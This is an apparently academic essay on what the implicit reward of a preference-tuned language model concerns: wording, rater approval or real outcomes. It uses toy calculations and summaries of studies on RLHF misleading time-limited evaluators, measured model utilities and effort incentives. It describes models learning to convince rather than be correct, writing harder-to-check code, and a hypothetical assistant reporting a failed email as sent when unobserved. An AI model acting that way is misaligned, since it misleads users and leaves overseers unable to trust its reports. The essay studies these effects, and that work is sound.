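A reward in preference tuning takes a prompt and a completion and returns a number. Nothing else goes into it, so two states of the world that produce the same text get the same reward. Suppose a user asks whether a certain bakery is open today, without giving the date, and the model can't look it up. The bakery opens five days in seven. "Yes" is true on Monday and false on Sunday, but the prompt and the reply are identical on both days, so even raters who check the facts can supply only an average. If r(x, y, w) is the score of reply y to prompt x when the world is in state w, training works with

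$$\bar r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[r(x,y,w)\mid x\big]$$

If a true reply earns one point, "Yes" averages 5/7 and "No" averages 2/7. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e^(3/7), about 1.5, on every day of the week. Better raters wouldn't make the odds depend on the actual day, because the model's own probabilities also depend only on the text.

Even though this tells us what goes into the reward, we can still describe what the tuned model favours in several ways. An examiner reads only the script, but one student may aim for a certain style of essay, another for the examiner's good opinion, and another for getting the history right. Similarly, we can say that a tuned model favours replies with a certain wording and form (the text reading), replies that raters would mark highly (the approval reading), or states of the world, such as the user knowing the capital of France (the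 world reading).

Behaviour on the training prompts can't distinguish these readings, however many samples are drawn. If all three assign the same reward differences between replies to a prompt, they predict the same tuned model and the same implicit rewards. The approval reading matches the raters' judgments by definition. The text reading matches them because a reward model computes its score from the text, and the world reading matches them wherever raters know the facts and reward replies that convey them. The readings differ only in cases like the last two below, which are invented.

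| Case | Text reading | Approval reading | World reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | "Paris." | "Paris." | "Paris." |
| Capital of Australia, when most raters believe it is Sydney | Either city, in a short direct reply | "Sydney." | "Canberra." |
| A request to email Ana, when the email fails and raters see only the reply | "I've emailed Ana." | "I've emailed Ana." | Try again, or report the failure |

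MacDermott and colleagues' measure assigns a system no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. By this measure, if a model only answers questions, its implicit reward can concern the world only through the effect of its answers on readers.

### When raters and facts disagree

Training can push a model towards replies that hurried raters misjudge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this on two tasks with known right answers. It distinguishes correctness from both the judgement of a person with limited time and the automatic score used in training, and defines all three as functions of an input and an output. Even correctness can be defined this way in these tasks, because the input contains the passage or the programming problem.

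Wen and colleagues trained two models, first to imitate good solutions and then with reinforcement learning. In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. They used two reward models for reading, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and one to people's preferences in general chat. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which mimicked the few simple tests that people wrote in a pilot study. After training, people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

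| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, fitted to this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, fitted to general chat | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, it improved, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the algorithm could teach the task, and the models in the three runs got better at convincing people because of the score they were trained on.

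These results count against the world reading, at least for a goal such as "the user gets the right answer", but they don't decide between the approval and text readings. The tuned model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though training had never used those tests. This favours the approval reading, but a program that handles simple inputs passes simple tests whoever writes them. The incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made evaluators rely on their tests. This looks like a strategy against evaluators, but it may be a by-product of optimizing for two tests, because the training score for programs came from running them and never involved a reader.

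Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model from ordinary RLHF. We might expect a model that tracked the truth and hid it from raters to leave some internal trace, but one detector's failure is weak evidence that no trace exists. Both models were small, so larger models may behave differently.

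### When actions have consequences

A model with tools can search the web, run a program or edit a file, and the result comes back as text that the model didn't write. The reward may depend on that result, or on something that never enters the text, such as whether a website still works after the model's changes. The reward's domain can then include the world, although the model's probabilities still depend only on the text it has read.

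Let h be the history so far, a an action and o the observation that follows, which the environment produces with probability P(o | h, a). A whole run, or trajectory, τ has probability

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The factor P is the same for the base model and the tuned model, so it cancels from the KL penalty, which counts only changes in the model's own choices. The identity behind the tilt still holds for trajectories:

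$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi,p^*),\qquad p^*(\tau)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where p0 is the base model's distribution over trajectories. But the tilted distribution p* also changes the odds of the observations, and no policy can do that. The best policy is the one whose trajectories come closest to p* while the odds stay as they are.

Suppose the base model chooses "safe" or "risky" with probability 0.5 each, and β is 1. Safe always earns ln 2. Risky earns ln 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The average of e^r is 2 for safe and 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 for risky, so tilting whole trajectories gives risky a probability of 2.9/4.9, or 59 per cent. The tilt also raises the risky option's chance of paying out to 69 per cent (2/2.9), although the real chance is still 10 per cent. With the odds held fixed, the optimal policy depends on the average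 reward, which is 0.693 for safe and 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.300 for risky. It weights the options by e^0.693 = 2 and e^0.300 = 1.35, and so picks risky 40 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Chance of risky | Expected reward | Reward minus KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 50% | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Action probabilities from tilted trajectories | 59% | 0.460 | 0.443 |
| Optimal policy with the odds fixed | 40% | 0.535 | 0.516 |
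| Always risky | 100% | 0.300 | −0.394 |

The policy obtained by tilting trajectories does worse than the base model on the objective it was meant to optimize. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attributes this to inference that treats the environment's random outcomes as if the agent controlled them, and corrects it by holding the environment's probabilities fixed. We then compute the soft value by averaging exponentiated rewards over the model's choices and taking an ordinary average over the environment's outcomes.

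Return-conditioned policies can make the same mistake. Decision Transformer (2021) trains a network on recorded runs labelled with their total reward, then conditions it on a high total to generate a new run. Every run that earned ln 20 in the example chose risky, so a network that learned the records perfectly would always choose risky when conditioned on ln 20. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses this failure. Fine-tuning an agent on its successful runs has a version of the same problem. Weighting the runs by e^r teaches the 59 per cent policy, and keeping only the highest-reward runs teaches the model always to choose risky. Policy-gradient training avoids the problem if it samples enough runs, because the nine in ten risky runs that fail also count towards the risky action's score.

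The two calculations agree when the text so far determines the result of every action, as it does with a calculator. The contents of a file that the model hasn't opened count as chance, even if they never change. In a text-only task, all later randomness comes from the model's own sampling, which training can change, so tilting whole texts is exact. The description of a tuned model as its base model conditioned on success therefore applies to agents only when the text determines the results of their actions.

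The reward inferred from the tuned model also becomes less informative. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward is −0.216 for the risky option and 0.178 for the safe one. The gap of 0.394 is the difference between their average rewards. A risky option that always gave a reward of 0.300 would produce the same implicit rewards, so an observer who sees only the action probabilities can't recover the reward for each outcome.

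Changing the odds would be a more informative test, much as moving the gap in the wall was in Fu and colleagues' maze. Suppose the observer tells the model that risky now pays out half the time. The average reward for risky is then ½ ln 20, so a model that favours the payouts should pick risky 69 per cent of the time. A model that merely learned to favour the word "safe" should still pick risky 40 per cent of the time.

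Even if a model's implicit reward favours some outcomes over others, those outcomes may involve only a small part of the world. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player while considering only the positions that legal moves can reach.

### Whether a language model can want something

The world reading credits a model with something like desires, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are rational given them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view, and a related one based on dispositions to act, to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. One such agent, in a simulated town, was described as having the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Given what it observed, it was disposed to act in ways that would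 tend to make the party succeed. On these views, this disposition supports crediting it with a desire for the party to succeed.

The agent got this goal from its written description, so a base model given the same description might behave the same way. An interpretationist could therefore credit either the base model or the tuned one with desires under the right prompt. Tuning would matter if it produced a desire that shows up across many prompts that don't describe it.

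Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider evidence from new names. Models seem to produce new names that refer to new things, which is hard to explain if they only pass on meanings from text that people wrote. One explanation is that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about desires. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of mental representation, but answer only tentatively whether a model's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as attempts to promote goals.

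*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes representationalists as searching inside the network for representations that could constitute beliefs, desires and intentions. This search could give an answer that output probabilities can't. But finding a representation of an outcome isn't enough, because a base model predicting a detective story needs to represent the murder whether or not anything in the network favours it.

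Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. If they are right, a model's reply doesn't itself describe a situation that we could say the model favours. This objection has less force against models with tools. A command that deletes a file will delete it whether or not it has a meaning, and a model could be disposed to bring about such effects even if its sentences were meaningless.

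### Measured preferences over outcomes

Instead of settling what a desire is, we can ask whether a model's choices between outcomes are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They asked 23 models which of two implied states of the world they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome:

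$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every variance is 0.5, a difference of 1 in mean utility predicts a preference 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with model size. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a preference cycle. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

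The models Mazeika and colleagues list are all chat models, so their results don't show what tuning added. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. If so, base models would already have part of the pattern, but they would have to ask base models the same questions to check, as Marks and colleagues did in their coin experiment.

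When a model answers "A" to one of these questions, the outcome it chose does not occur. The answers are consistent with a preference for the outcome, but also with a tendency to pick the letter next to the better-sounding description, as the text reading predicts. The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates between outcomes, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. These rates depend on a further step, in which Mazeika and colleagues fit U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country and compare the curves.

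#### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities stayed stable when they translated or reworded the questions, relabelled the options, or put unrelated programming logs in front. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that these changes leave the task the same. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which made them while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task.

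For utilities over 50 outcomes, the broad order between categories held when the task changed, but the order within categories varied a good deal. The median change in the exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. These findings are compatible because, on the curve for U(N), a small shift in utility produces a large change in the rate. For example, if a is 0.5 (an invented value), raising b by 0.45 divides the number of lives needed to reach a given utility by e^0.9, about 2.5. This sensitivity makes the exchange rates the least secure part of the results.

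A separate test asked the models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has the better "vibes". Changing the surrounding task shifted their choices significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons between two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the least, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more stable. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a measured utility is a property of a model in a particular context. Asking the question without a surrounding task is one such context, with its own bias, so the result can't serve as an average of the others.

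The shifts fit the text reading well, because a Reddit post and a school essay call for different opinions. They don't rule out the world reading, because a person who writes a news article for an employer may also choose examples that don't reflect their own preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for a related gap by comparing the principles a model states with the choices it makes in concrete situations, including differently worded versions of the same choice.

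#### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when its work would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome the prompt had named.

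| Comparison | Share won by the condition named first | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" author against "skilled" author | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their writing. They could write better on the same tasks, since directly asking them to make an effort improved their work. Calling a model "world-class" helped more than offering to fund an outcome it had ranked high, even though the phrase changes nothing in the world. This is easy to explain if the implicit reward concerns only text, because the phrase describes the sort of author whose work should follow.

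The result for harmful causes looks more like a preference about the world, as though the model wrote worse on purpose to keep the cause from winning. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and a habit of writing worse around harmful content would produce the same result.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the world reading. First, a model may treat the sponsor as fiction, and so have no reason to think its effort affects the outcome. Second, in three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones were lives saved, so a model might have reason to work hard for any of them. Zhou and Ackerman partly answer the second objection, because models did no better when offered preferred outcomes than when offered nothing.

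They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A fitted utility may therefore predict what a model recommends much better than what it works to achieve. Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Trhlik and colleagues dispute that the choices are consistent when the questions are asked in one way. The dispute in 2026 is about whether that consistency extends to other tasks and affects what the models do.

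### Experiments that would separate the readings

To tell the readings apart, an experimenter has to change one of the things they refer to while keeping the others fixed. The readings predict the following for a tuned model with tools.

| Change | Text reading | Approval reading | World reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The experimenter rewords the options | The choice may shift | It shifts only if raters' taste would | No shift |
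| The payout of an action becomes more likely | No shift | It shifts if raters see the result | The choice follows the new odds |
| The email program reports success but sends nothing | The model reports success | It reports success if raters can't see the outbox | It checks the outbox and tries again |
| The prompt says that a grader will check the facts | No shift | Accuracy rises | Accuracy was already as high as the model could make it |

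Researchers should also run the same tests on the base model, with a prompt that describes an assistant at work. If the base model also checks the outbox, tuning has at most made an existing behaviour more common. A second useful control is a pair of models that differ only in their training reward, such as Wen and colleagues' models, which were trained from the same starting point, one on approval and the other on correctness. If the model trained on correctness keeps checking its work on tasks unlike those in training, that would support the view that the implicit reward concerns the world.

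It is hard to test whether the implicit reward concerns the world or only text, because the model learns about every change through text. Someone who thinks it concerns only text can always explain a result afterwards by adding a condition, such as that the model favours accurate wording when the prompt mentions a grader. So the experimenter has to write down the predictions in advance, and a shorter explanation is preferable to one that needs a new condition for every result.

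The approval and world readings are harder to separate, because a model that favours approval acts like one that favours the outcome whenever it expects someone to find out. The experimenter can vary that expectation by telling the model that a grader will check with probability q. Suppose an email has failed and the model can either try again, which lowers the reward by 0.5, or report success. The base model does each half the time, β is 1, and a retry always works. Under the world reading, leaving the email unsent lowers the reward by 5. Under the approval reading, it does so only if the grader checks.

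| Chance that the grader looks | Retries, approval reading | Retries, world reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |

The two columns are the same when the grader always looks, as on training prompts where raters can see everything that matters. The readings differ most when the model believes that nobody will look. That belief is hard to produce in a model that has read about such experiments, because the model may suspect that the experimenter is watching.
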